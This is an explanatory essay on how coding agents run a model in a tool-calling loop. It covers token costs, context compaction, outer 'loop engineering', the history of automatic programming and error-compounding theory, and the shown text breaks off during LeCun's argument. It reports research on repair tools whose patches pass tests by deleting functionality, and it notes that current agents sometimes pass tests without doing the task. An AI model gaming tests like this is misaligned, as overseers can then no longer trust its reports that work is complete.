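# Coding agents as loops of model calls, and whether they change the nature of software development

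## How a coding agent works: a model called in a loop

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to write, run and change software. A person describes a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the agent reads the files, edits them, runs the tests and reports back, often without further input. Widely used commercial agents include Anthropic's Claude Code, released in February 2025, and OpenAI's Codex. OpenCode is an open-source agent.

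The language model inside a coding agent only takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and puts out another sequence. It cannot open a file or start a program. A second piece of software does that, called the harness, which some writers call the "scaffold". The harness assembles the text for the model, sends it, reads the reply and carries out any action requested in it. Each request to the model is a model call, and each action requested in a reply is a tool call. A tool is a function that the harness offers, such as running a shell command or replacing lines in a file.

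Until recently, people used the word "agent" to mean many different things. The programmer Simon Willison had collected 211 definitions from other people before he settled on this one in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.) The phrase "to achieve a goal" is there because the loop has a stopping condition. The definition does not include planning, autonomy or long-term memory, and an agent needs no special machinery for them.

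### Where the design came from

The loop predates coding agent products. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave Google's PaLM model a few worked examples that alternated between written thoughts, actions, and the observations those actions returned. To answer questions, the model could take three actions: search Wikipedia for a page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. A thought had no effect on the outside world, but it was added to the text the model received at the next step, along with every earlier action and observation.

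Acting changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. When Yao and colleagues sorted a sample of failures by hand, invented facts accounted for 56% of them where the model had only reasoned, and none where it could also search. But the loop introduced another kind of failure, in which the model sometimes got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) applied this loop to whole code repositories. It was evaluated on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks drawn from real issues in twelve Python projects and graded by the projects' own tests. An earlier system that retrieved likely files and wrote a patch in a single attempt had solved 3.8% of the tasks. SWE-agent, running GPT-4 Turbo in a loop, solved 12.5%. Those percentages are now only of historical interest, but much of the engineering has lasted. The harness showed the model a file a hundred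 lines at a time, rejected edits that failed a syntax check, and shortened all but the last five observations to a single line each. On a smaller set of tasks, this tailored interface did clearly better than a bare Linux shell.

### The algorithm

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, worked from the source code of Codex and found the same core loop in Claude Code, OpenCode, Gemini CLI and Goose. Slightly simplified, it goes like this:

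```
history = system prompt + tool descriptions + user's request
repeat:
    if history is too long: history = compact(history)
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history
    for each tool call in reply:
        result = run(tool call)
        add result to history
until reply contains no tool call
show reply to user
```

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the harness puts at the start of every call. Codex's is several hundred lines long and includes details such as which search command is fastest. The compaction line matters only in long runs.

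These ten lines contain no plan and nothing specific to software. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes three phases of work (gather context, take action, verify results), but no line of the loop corresponds to any of them. When these phases occur, it is because the model outputs requests for a file, then an edit, then a test run. Willison writes in *How coding agents work* that a working version takes a few dozen lines of code, but that a good one takes much more work.

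### One bug fix, call by call

Tirmazi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Codex to fix a TypeError in a file called main.py. Python raises a TypeError when an operation receives the wrong kind of value.

On the first call, the model receives the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's one-sentence request, but not the contents of main.py. It replies that it will read the file and, in the same reply, makes a tool call for the shell command `cat main.py`, which prints the file's contents. The harness runs the command on the user's machine, then adds the reply and the printed contents to the history.

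The second call sends all of that again, along with the code. The reply identifies the fault on line 42 and includes a request to run `apply_patch`, a tool for editing files, with the proposed change as its argument. The harness makes the edit on disk and adds a short confirmation to the history.

The third call again sends everything so far, and the model replies with a request to run `pytest`, a program that runs a project's tests. The harness runs it and adds the output. If a test has failed, the next call includes the error message, and the model will probably reply with another edit. The main thing the loop adds to a single model call is this output from running the code, which generated text about the code can't replace.

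If the tests pass, the fourth call returns a message that the bug is fixed, with no tool call. The condition on the loop's second-to-last line is then true, so the harness shows the message and returns control to the user.

The run ended because of the form of the model's reply. The loop itself did not verify that the bug was gone, and the harness would have stopped in the same way if the model had skipped `pytest` and announced success after the edit. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary session of this kind stops when Claude judges that the task is complete or that it needs more context. A check runs in the inner loop only if the model requests it or somebody has built it into the harness.

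### What persists between calls

The model retains nothing between the second call and the third, or between any other calls, as Willison explains. It appears to work continuously because the harness resends the whole conversation every time. OpenAI lets programs refer to an earlier response by an identifier instead of sending it again, but Codex doesn't use this option. According to Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, this is because requests that carry their full context are simpler for the provider to handle and suit customers who do not allow OpenAI to store their data.

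A coding agent can therefore use different models at different steps. The harness can send the accumulated history to a second model halfway through a bug fix, and that model will continue from the first one's output as if it were its own.

Files also persist. The edit to main.py stays on disk whatever happens to the history, and the model can request the file again in a later call. Many projects therefore keep lasting instructions in a file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of every session.

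The word "long" often blurs three things that *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes: the number of steps a task needs, the number of tokens a model can take in at once (its context window), and whether information survives from one session to the next. These vary independently. A model with a small context window can work through a thousand-step task if the harness keeps summarising, and a model with an enormous window can still start each session without any information from the last.

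### What the repetition costs

Providers charge by the token, so replaying the history costs money. If each call adds *k* tokens, the first call sends *k*, the second 2*k*, and the *n*th *nk*. The total is *k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*), or *k*·*n*(*n*+1)/2. Take 50 calls that add 2,000 tokens each. The final history is 100,000 tokens long, but the harness has sent 2.55 million. With 100 calls the figure is 10.1 million, so twice the steps means about four times the input. (*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) runs the same formula backwards, to recover the average length of a turn from logs that held only totals.)

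Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* by running eight models four times on each of 500 SWE-bench problems. Agentic coding used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single-turn reasoning problem, and most of the difference was input. They call the growth exponential, but resending a history that lengthens at a steady rate makes the total grow quadratically. The length of the history also doesn't explain the whole cost. On the same problem, the most expensive of the four runs typically cost twice as much as the cheapest without being more accurate, and the expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

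In practice, caching removes most of the cost. When a new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as a recent one, the provider can reuse its earlier computation for those tokens and charge roughly a tenth of the normal input price, according to *Silent and Costly* (2026). *Context Has a Price* (2026) writes the cost of a run as *U* + *cC* + *pO*, where *U*, *C* and *O* count the uncached input, cached input and output tokens, and *c* and *p* are the prices of cached input and output relative to uncached input. In the 50-call example, with perfect caching, *U* is 100,000 and *C* is 2.45 million. At *c* = 0.1, the input costs as much as 345,000 uncached tokens, 86% less than it would without caching.

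A real deployment had a similar result. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one organisation's use of Claude Code involved 15.31 billion input tokens and 20.2 million output tokens. The cache supplied 99.3% of the input, and caching cut the cost by 88.6%.

Bolin goes further and says that cache hits make the cost of running the model linear in the length of the conversation. That is a fair description of the computation, but the bill still has a quadratic term unless cached tokens are free. In the example, going from 50 calls to 100 multiplies the input cost by about three and a half.

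Caching also limits how a harness should change the history. Only an exact match counts, so Codex records a change of settings by adding a message at the end, because editing the old message would break the match for everything after it. An early bug caused cache misses by listing the available tools in a varying order. For the same reason, deleting stale material from the middle of a history can make a run more expensive even though it sends fewer tokens.

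### Compaction, and what it loses

A long run eventually fills the context window, and the harness then has to shorten the history, a step called compaction. Quality tends to decline before the window is full because models reason less well over very long inputs, a problem practitioners call context rot.

Some methods delete parts of the history. OpenCode, for example, can blank out the results of old tool calls, much as SWE-agent did in 2024. More commonly, the model writes a summary that replaces the history. Codex's prompt for this step, reprinted in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), is for a "handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task". The phrase "another LLM" is accurate even when the same model resumes the task, because the model keeps nothing between calls.

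If the test output in the TypeError example had been huge, a summary might have kept the diagnosis of line 42 but dropped the failure messages, and the next call would have no record of what was still broken. If the summary dropped the earlier decision instead, the model might repeat the same investigation.

The full transcript usually still exists on disk, and it would be safer to summarise from it afresh each time. But Tirmazi and colleagues report that, with Claude Fable 5, turning an 800,000-token history into a 100,000-token summary costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes for a single query. So harnesses carry the existing summary forward and make each later summary partly from the one before it.

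Compaction is difficult because the harness must choose what to keep before anyone knows what the run will need. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a standard problem in communication theory, in which one party sends a single short message and another must use it to answer a question the sender has not seen. They also tested Anthropic's compaction service on a list of 15,000 items, after telling it that the only questions would be whether a given item was on the list. Its answers afterwards were close to guesses, while a Bloom filter, a simple data structure designed to answer such questions, did far better in the same space. The test was harsh, and a long list of arbitrary items is not much like the contents of a coding session.

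In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested compaction in conditions closer to ordinary work, forcing it at various points in long coding and research tasks. Scores barely changed for the two models with million-token windows that compacted often enough to judge, but the summaries lost some of the tasks' rules. In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild a program without copying the original, using the internet or wrapping the existing binary. The first summary dropped about one of these three rules on average, and the tenth about two, even though the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 losing 0.51 rules per compaction and GPT-5.3-Codex losing 2.73.

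The same pattern appeared in 44 recorded sessions between real users and agents. Summaries omitted 19% of the users' 269 instructions overall, but they omitted about 36% of the instructions on how to work or what to leave alone, compared with 6% of the statements of what to build. Salle and colleagues attribute this gap to the files, since a half-built feature is on disk for the next call to read, while "don't touch the database code" may exist only in the conversation. Language models extracted the instructions and judged whether they were lost, and a second judge put the overall loss at 24.5%, so the exact rates are uncertain, but judging error is less likely to explain the sixfold gap.

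Harness builders have several remedies. Gemini CLI follows each summary with another model call to check for critical omissions, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026). *AutoCompact* (2026) trains a model to compact at natural breaks, such as after finding the cause of a bug and before fixing it, and always keeps the original task word for word. The simplest remedy is to put any instruction that must last in a file that the harness loads every time, which *Crustify* (Momeu, Arvinte and colleagues, 2026) describes as standard practice.

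### The loop around the loop

The steps described so far all happen inside one run. When the run stops, a person normally reads the result and types the next request. *The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026) distinguishes the familiar inner loop, which operates within a run, from an outer loop, in which a program decides whether the work is really finished when the agent reports that it is done. If it is not, the program continues the session, starts a new one or passes the task to another machine.

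Its best-known form is a single line of shell script. Huntley (2025), in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, named the technique after the hapless boy in *The Simpsons*:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The line feeds a file of instructions to Claude Code, waits for the run to finish, and repeats indefinitely. Every run begins with an empty history, so anything it needs from earlier runs has to be in the repository. Huntley keeps the specifications in one folder and a prioritised list of unfinished work in another file. The prompt tells the agent to pick the most important item, do only that, run the tests for it, update the list and commit the change. Restarting often keeps each history short, and every run reads the instructions in full, so none of their detail is lost through summarising.

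Huntley was using Ralph to build a new programming language, and openly describes what went wrong. The agent's text searches sometimes missed existing code, so it wrote the same code again. It also left placeholders where working functions should have been. Some mornings the code did not compile, and Huntley had to choose between discarding the night's work and writing new prompts to rescue it. The specifications defined one keyword twice, for opposing purposes, and the error went unnoticed for a month while further runs built on the mistake. Huntley guards against these problems with what he calls back pressure, which is anything that rejects bad code automatically and quickly, such as type checkers, tests and static analysers.

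Vendors then built the idea into their products. Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, date Claude Code's `/loop` command to March 2026, with goal commands in Codex and Claude Code following in April and May. Osmani (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, explains that `/loop` reruns a prompt at intervals, while `/goal` keeps the agent going until a stated condition holds, such as all tests in a folder passing, and that in Claude Code a separate small model checks the condition after every turn. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, describes similar devices in other harnesses, including one that has a language model judge each finished run and another that can stop the agent from exiting.

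Osmani's post of 7 June 2026 named the practice "loop engineering", which means replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent. Advocates and sceptics disagree about how new this is and how well it works. It was not yet common in public code that summer. Lulla and colleagues found signs of autonomous loops in 217 of 36,710 repositories, though a loop run from a private machine would leave little trace there.

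### Three tests

Given how coding agents work, three things should help show whether they change the nature of software development or only speed it up: what people write, how they ensure that code is correct, and which work is scarce.

In Huntley's project, people write a prompt and some specifications, and the agent generates the program. If developers who use agents still mainly write and read source code, the loop only helps them produce it faster. Agents change software development more deeply only if developers' main work becomes maintaining instructions and checks, and they treat the code much as they now treat compiler output.

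An agent stops when the model stops requesting tools, which doesn't show that the code is correct. That assurance has to come from a compiler, a test suite, a reference program to compare against, or a reviewer. Programmers relied on all of these long before agents, but usually someone on the team also understood the code. It would be new to accept software based on these checks alone and have it work reliably.

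Huntley thinks that generating code has become easy and that the hard part is now making sure it is the right code. Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, similarly finds that agents do best on problems with clear success criteria, and that a good test suite makes them much more valuable. These are practitioners' impressions. If they are right, delays and working hours in real projects should have shifted from writing code to specifying and reviewing it. Researchers can measure this shift.

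## The historical record: earlier ways of automating programming

In the 1950s, "automatic programming" usually meant what programmers now call compiling. Researchers later used the phrase, or claimed the same goal, for techniques based on proofs, rules, examples, random search and language models. These techniques differ in what a person had to supply, what the machine did with it, and what reason people had to trust the result. Comparing them shows how much of a coding agent is new.

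### Compilers

The mathematician Grace Hopper worked on the UNIVAC, an early commercial computer whose users had to write out its instructions one at a time. *The Education of a Computer* (Hopper, 1952) described a "compiling routine" that would do most of this writing. The user broke a formula into operations from a catalogue. To compute *e*^(−*x*²) sin *cx*, the steps were to square *x*, raise *e* to minus the result, multiply *x* by *c*, take the sine, and multiply the two values. Each operation had a code, such as `amc` for multiplying by a constant. The routine fetched a ready-made piece of program for each code, adjusted its addresses and joined the pieces into one program.

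People could trust the compiler's output because they had already tested the pieces it was built from. Hopper (1955), in *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers*, reasoned that if the library, compiler and hardware were all sound, any remaining bugs would be in the logic of the original problem statement. The time from flow chart to running program could fall from weeks to minutes.

Hopper cautioned that the compiler helped mainly with coding and debugging, which took 15% of the preparation time. The other 85% went to analysing the problem, defining it and planning the program. Nobody could yet tell a computer to "write my payroll checks" and push a button, partly because "gross pay", unlike sin *x*, which means the same thing everywhere, would probably need a different subroutine at every installation.

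In its preliminary report on Fortran, a language that let scientists write something close to ordinary algebra, IBM (1954) forecast that the system "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". It estimated that these usually took more than three quarters of the time needed to solve a problem.

If a tool eliminates an activity that takes a share *s* of the total time, the work goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Hopper's estimate of 15% gives a factor of 1.18, and IBM's 75% gives a factor of 4. The two shares don't measure quite the same thing, since Hopper left out the time the finished program spent running and counted detailed flow charts as planning. Still, the dispute over how much of programming is coding dates back to the first compilers.

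Fortran saved a lot of time on at least one job that its designers described. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes a programmer who took a one-day course, spent some time with the manual, and wrote a program of 47 statements in four hours. The IBM 704 computer took six minutes to compile them into about 1,000 machine instructions. The programmer estimated that writing those by hand might have taken three days, plus debugging. The program's first output was wrong. The programmer studied it, found the mistake in one of the statements, rewrote that statement and recompiled the program, which then gave the correct result.

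This is the same cycle as in the TypeError example in the previous section. In 1957 a person wrote the program, the machine compiled and ran it, and the person read the result and corrected the code.

The main doubt about Fortran concerned speed. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, recalled that earlier automatic systems had slowed computers by a factor of five or ten. Some promoters had also advertised systems with "almost human abilities" to understand what users wanted, but these turned out to be awkward clerical aids. Backus's team believed that people might reject Fortran if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones, so the team treated the translator as the real problem and the design of the language as a simple prelude.

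Once compiled programs were fast enough, most programmers could stop reading machine code. They could do so because a compiler is supposed to preserve the meaning of every statement and normally produces the same program each time from the same source and settings. Anyone who finds a bug corrects the source and compiles again. Compilers changed what people write, so they pass the first of the three tests for a change in the nature of software development.

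### Proofs and knowledge bases

A Fortran programmer still had to specify how to compute the answer. Deductive synthesis, which Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger developed in the late 1970s, required only a logical description of the answer. For example, a programmer could specify the whole-number square root, without giving a method for finding it, by requiring that for any whole number *a* ≥ 0, the program return a whole number *z* such that *z*² ≤ *a* < (*z* + 1)².

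Manna and Waldinger (1979), in *Synthesis*, presented a working system called DEDALUS that rewrote specifications of this kind, rule by rule, until they became programs. They then recast the task as proving a theorem. In general form the theorem reads:

∀*a* (*P*(*a*) → ∃*z* *R*(*a*, *z*))

Here *P* is the condition on the input and *R* is the required relation between input and output. The proof must be constructive, meaning that it shows how to find *z* as well as that some *z* exists. A split into cases in the proof becomes an "if" in the program, and mathematical induction becomes a function that calls itself.

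This was a much stronger guarantee than a set of tests, because the proof covers every permitted input, but it was also hard to obtain. In *Deductive Synthesis of the Unification Algorithm*, Manna and Waldinger (1981) derived a procedure for unification, which finds substitutions that make two expressions identical. They worked out the derivation by hand because it was beyond the synthesis systems of the time, and they identified what a theorem prover would need to repeat it.

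A second difficulty would remain even with a perfect theorem prover. David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned in 1985 from a panel advising the US "Star Wars" missile-defence programme because he believed its software could never be trustworthy. He pointed out in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. The specification might be wrong or incomplete, so no proof could show that the program would do what people expected.

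Other researchers therefore worked on how to obtain specifications. *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming* (Balzer, 1985) argues that automatic programming needs a way to acquire the specification as well as a compiler to process it. Barstow's *A Perspective on Automatic Programming* argues that knowledge of the application is at least as important as deduction or knowledge of programming. Barstow based this view on studying software for interpreting oil well measurements.

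Rich's *Overview of the Programmer's Apprentice* describes an MIT project in which the programmer would do the difficult parts of design and implementation, and the machine would be a "junior partner and critic" that kept track of details. People describe today's coding assistants in much the same terms.

The project's demonstration system, KBEmacs, was a text editor with a library of standard program fragments, which the programmer combined and filled in by issuing commands. Waters (1985) reported in *KBEmacs* that the commands could be up to about ten times shorter than the resulting program. KBEmacs worked on Ada and Lisp programs of realistic size, but Waters conceded in *The Programmer's Apprentice* that it was neither fast nor robust enough. Rich and Waters (1986), in *The Programmer's Apprentice*, then proposed a version that would make many design decisions itself and detect contradictions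 and omissions in a specification, which they illustrated with a scenario. In 2015, *Towards a Programmer's Apprentice Again* judged that such an assistant had not been practical when the group first proposed it.

People had to write the rules and fragments in these knowledge bases by hand. A language model gains comparable knowledge from training on existing code, which covers far more domains than oil wells. However, nobody has checked that knowledge piece by piece, the way Hopper's colleagues checked their library.

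### Examples and tests in place of specifications

It is often easier to give examples of what a program should do than to write a specification. The spreadsheet system Sumit Gulwani described in 2011, which became the FlashFill feature in Microsoft Excel, generates programs from only a few examples. A user with a column of full names types the initials for the first row, and the system searches a small language of text operations for programs that produce exactly that output. It ranks simpler programs higher and applies the top one to the remaining rows.

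Many programs can fit the same examples but behave differently on other inputs, so the chosen program is guaranteed only to fit the examples given. If a row comes out wrong, the user corrects it and the correction becomes another example. This works well because the language is small, the search is quick, and a person can see at a glance whether the column looks right.

GenProg, which Westley Weimer, ThanhVu Nguyen, Claire Le Goues and Stephanie Forrest introduced in 2009, applied search to bugs in ordinary C programs. It is the closest precedent for a coding agent. A person supplied the program's source code and a test suite in which at least one test failed because of the bug and the others passed. GenProg then worked roughly like this:

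1. Run the tests and note which statements the failing test executes, since the bug is probably among them.
2. Create many variants of the program by deleting one of those statements, or by putting in a statement copied from elsewhere in the same program.
3. Run the tests on every variant and score it by the tests it passes.
4. Keep the better variants, combine and alter them, and repeat.
5. Stop when a variant passes every test, then strip out any edits that turn out to be unnecessary.

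In 2012 Le Goues and colleagues reported that GenProg, an automated repair tool, had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for about $8 each. It needed no logical specification or knowledge base, and it worked on large existing programs. Like a coding agent, it proposed a change, tried it and used the result to guide the next proposal.

GenProg's feedback was only a score, however, whereas a coding agent receives the text of the failure, including the error message and line number. GenProg also had no description of what the code was for. It was stricter in one respect, because it could not report success until every test had passed, while the basic agent loop can end without running the tests.

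### What the GenProg patches did

In 2015 Zichao Qi, Fan Long, Sara Achour and Martin Rinard re-examined the patches from GenProg and two related systems: RSRepair, which replaced the genetic search with a random one, and AE, a deterministic successor. They distinguished plausible patches, which pass all the tests, from correct patches, which fix the bug without breaking anything else. Earlier evaluations had tended to merge the two properties, and according to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), researchers had seldom judged repair systems by correctness before 2015.

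Qi and colleagues found mistakes in the original testing set-up. Some scripts, for instance, checked only the exit code a program returned when it finished, not its output. After they corrected these errors, only 18 of GenProg's 55 repaired bugs still had a patch that passed the tests. Only 2 of those 18 had a correct patch, and the other 16 had patches that passed every test but were still wrong.

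*How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) recounts that most of the plausible patches, and even most of the correct ones, amounted to removing functionality. If a program crashes while processing a certain kind of input, deleting the code that handles that input will stop the crash, and the patch will pass unless another test requires that code to work. To show this, Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that could only remove functionality. It produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg, RSRepair or AE.

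The problem found in one set of C programs also appeared in Java. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) tested Java versions of GenProg and Kali, along with a third tool, on real Java bugs. Together the tools produced test-passing patches for 47 bugs, but an analyst who read the patches by hand found a correct one for only 9 of those bugs. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* also describes a separate study of 998 bugs, which found that patches often broke functions that the tests barely covered, and that test suites with better coverage led to better patches.

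This is usually called overfitting, because the patch fits the tests but misses the behaviour they were meant to sample. A modest test suite can serve human programmers well because they are normally trying to write the right program and the tests catch their slips, whereas GenProg's search optimized only for passing the tests.

Better search would not have solved this, because a repair system needed information besides the tests to choose the right patch. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) examined all the patches that two later systems could consider. These typically included at most one correct patch per bug, while wrong patches that passed every test were usually orders of magnitude more common. Allowing more kinds of edits could even reduce the number of correct repairs, because the system came across more wrong patches first.

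A language model supplies that kind of information. It was trained on code that people wrote to do a job, and it can read the bug report, comments and function names, so it is much less likely than GenProg to propose deleting a feature at random. But the check has the same weakness whatever generates the candidates, and current agents sometimes pass their tests without doing the task.

### Codex in 2021: generation without feedback

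The first model that OpenAI called Codex was a language model trained on public code from GitHub. A person wrote the first line of a function and a docstring, which is a short description in English, and the model generated the rest. OpenAI's current product of the same name is an agent, but this model was not.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) counted a generated function as correct if it passed a set of unit tests. The problems came from HumanEval, which has 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, according to *Analysis of ChatGPT on Source Code* (2023). People wrote the problems by hand because Codex's training data already contained solutions to many published ones. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training, solved 32.2% of the problems with one attempt at each. When it had ten attempts at each problem, at least one passed for 59.5% of the problems,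 and when it had a hundred, at least one passed for 77.5%.

So Codex could also be used for generate and test, by drawing a hundred samples, running the tests and keeping one that passed. But no sample used an earlier sample's failure, and the model couldn't run code. In ordinary use, with a single attempt and no tests, the person who asked for the function was the only check. The model couldn't be relied on to write tests either, since a variant trained to write docstrings from code often added incorrect unit tests.

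Unlike the earlier methods, Codex could take an informal English sentence as input, without being restricted to a particular domain, and return ordinary code. The loop described in the previous section added tools and feedback to this kind of model.

### Parnas: automatic programming as a higher-level language

Parnas had heard about automatic programming throughout his career, and concluded that the phrase had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was then available". The oldest paper on it that he knew of was by Saul Gorn, from the 1940s, when programmers punched holes in paper tape. Gorn's system let them write a code such as CLA, and the computer then punched the right holes. That is an assembler, which nobody now regards as automatic programming. People later used the phrase for Fortran and other languages.

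He argued that if the input describes an algorithm, writing it is programming, and if it does not, the resulting program will usually be "woefully inefficient". He added that people make mistakes in non-algorithmic specifications too, so the effect on reliability was unclear.

Language models have removed the inefficiency, so Parnas's generalisation from the first forty years no longer holds on this point. A bug report that describes only a symptom contains no algorithm, yet an agent can turn it into a patch that is written in the same language as the surrounding program and runs at much the same speed.

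A request to an agent is also hard to see as a program in a higher-level language. A Fortran statement has a definite meaning, and the compiler has a bug if the machine code does something else. "Fix the TypeError in main.py" leaves open whether to convert the value, reject it or change the function that produced it. The agent may choose differently on different runs, and each choice could be a reasonable reading of the request. A Fortran programmer also keeps the source and can regenerate the machine code from it, whereas someone who uses an agent usually keeps the generated code, and the request may survive only in a log.

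Parnas's argument is stronger when applied to people who write long specifications and rerun agents against them. They keep their specifications, and some are detailed enough to describe algorithms. The specifications also contain the kind of mistake he predicted, such as the keyword that Huntley's defined twice with opposing meanings. These people are using English partly as a programming language, but without a definition of what each sentence means.

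Elsewhere in the same essays, Parnas called programming "a trial and error craft". People do not expect a program to be right the first time, and they spend at least as long testing and correcting it as they spent writing it. Deductive synthesis was an attempt to avoid trial and error, whereas the agent loop automates it. That may be why the loop applies to so much ordinary software, and why it is subject to the limits of testing.

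### Brooks: essential and accidental difficulty

Fred Brooks, who had written a well-known book on managing software projects, agreed with Parnas and gave a more general reason for doubt. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divided the difficulties of software into two kinds. Essential difficulties, which are inherent in software, lie in working out a large set of interlocking concepts in precise detail and testing whether they are right. Accidental difficulties come from how people currently produce software, and include awkward notation and slow machines.

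High-level languages had been the greatest advance so far, and most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Brooks argued that they worked by removing accidental difficulty, and that much less of this was left. Eliminating all the remaining accidental work would raise productivity tenfold only if it made up more than nine tenths of the total. Brooks did not believe it did, and predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade.

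Hopper and IBM differed on this calculation. Suppose a developer spends half their time expressing a design in code and getting it to run. An agent that does all of this instantly doubles the developer's speed. If the developer then has to spend a fifth of the original total checking unfamiliar code, the speedup falls to 1/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 1.4 times. These shares are invented, but they show why the speed at which an agent writes code is a poor guide to how fast a project will go.

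Much of the work the loop removes is accidental in Brooks's sense, such as fixing syntax errors, remembering the options of obscure commands, and rerunning the compiler after every edit. But the loop also does some of the work he called essential. One of his four essential properties of software is conformity, the need to fit in with other systems whose rules are arbitrary. Brooks counted this as essential because no redesign of the program can simplify it away. An agent can still often do this work by reading the documentation, calling the other system and looking at the error.

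Brooks showed that better ways of expressing a design cannot remove the work of designing, but his argument assumed that people would do that work. He considered artificial intelligence and dismissed it because the techniques of the day were specific to particular problems, so progress in speech recognition, for example, would do little for programming. A general model that chooses data structures and divides a program into modules, by contrast, is doing conceptual work. Experiments would have to show how much of this work it can do reliably, because the distinction between essence and accident cannot settle that question.

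Brooks's argument about requirements is stronger. He holds that the hardest part of building software is deciding exactly what to build, and that clients cannot specify a modern product completely and correctly until they have tried some versions of it. *Automatic Programming* (Rich and Waters, 1988), written by researchers in the field, also concluded that real requirements cannot be complete at first. An agent cannot find a requirement by searching a repository if nobody has decided on it yet.

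Agents can, however, make the next version quicker to try. Brooks himself recommended building rapid prototypes, so that clients can discover what they want, and growing a system from a running skeleton that at first does almost nothing. Both are easier when a working draft takes an afternoon. If agents ease the essential difficulty of requirements, this is the most likely way, but someone must still look at each version and know what is wrong with it.

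### What is old and what is new

Programs have generated and tested candidate code since at least GenProg. Coding agents add the ability to work from an informal request about almost any software, use the general tools programmers already use, and base each attempt on the content of the last result. But their users give up the repeatable output of a compiler and the proof that came with deductive synthesis.

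| Approach | What the person supplies | Same output each time? | Reason to trust the result | Use of feedback | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers | A program in a defined language | Normally yes | Translation preserves the program's meaning | Error messages go to the person | Any program a person can write out |
| Deductive synthesis | A logical specification | Yes, for a fixed proof | A proof, relative to the specification | None from running the program | Small, mathematical tasks |
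| Programmer's Apprentice | High-level commands and design decisions | Largely, given the same commands | Prepared fragments and the programmer's judgement | The programmer responds | Programs the library covers |
| FlashFill | Examples of input and output | Yes | Fits the examples; the user looks at the rest | Corrections become new examples | Text in spreadsheets |
| GenProg | A program and its tests | No, the search is random | Passes the tests | Test scores guide the search | Small repairs to existing programs |
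| Codex (2021) | A docstring | No, when sampled | None built in; tests or a reader afterwards | None between samples | Single functions |
| Coding agents | An informal request and a repository | Usually no | Whatever checks the agent or harness runs, and any review | Full text of results enters the next call | Most software work done through files and commands |

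## Theory: what repeated calls imply for reliability

A coding agent may need a hundred model calls for one task, and any of them can go wrong. The simplest way to estimate the agent's reliability is to multiply together each call's probability of success.

### The basic model

Suppose a task takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* whatever happened before it, and a single failure ruins the result. Then

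P(success) = *p*ⁿ

With *p* = 0.99, a task of 69 steps succeeds just under half the time, and a task of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. With *p* = 0.999, a task of 100 steps succeeds 90% of the time. This drop in the success rate as tasks get longer is called error compounding.

Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% cuts the error rate, *e* = 1 − *p*, to a tenth. When *e* is small, *p*ⁿ is close to exp(−*en*), so the chance of success depends on the product of the error rate and the number of steps. An agent with a tenth of the error rate can therefore take ten times as many steps with about the same chance of success. An agent would need an error rate of about one in 1.4 million to have an even chance of completing a million steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) approaches such rates by breaking a task into the smallest possible pieces.

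People often use the formula to explain why agents do badly. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) compared ways of turning an English question about a program into a search of its code. In one, a model called tools in a loop; in another, the model filled in a fixed form once, and ordinary software wrote the query. With the model Qwen 2.5 72B, the loop gave the right result in 25% of trials and the form in 58%. Narasimhan points out that if four tool calls each succeed 90% of the time, all four succeed only 66% of the time. That fits the result, but the form also gave the model far fewer ways to go wrong, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from compounding.

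### LeCun's argument

The best-known use of the formula is an argument against language models in general. These models are autoregressive, meaning they generate one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks then at Meta and New York University, said in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), that such models "are doomed". He reasoned that each token has some probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. He called this "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In the same lecture, he listed help with writing code among the things these models do well, and using tools among the things they do badly.

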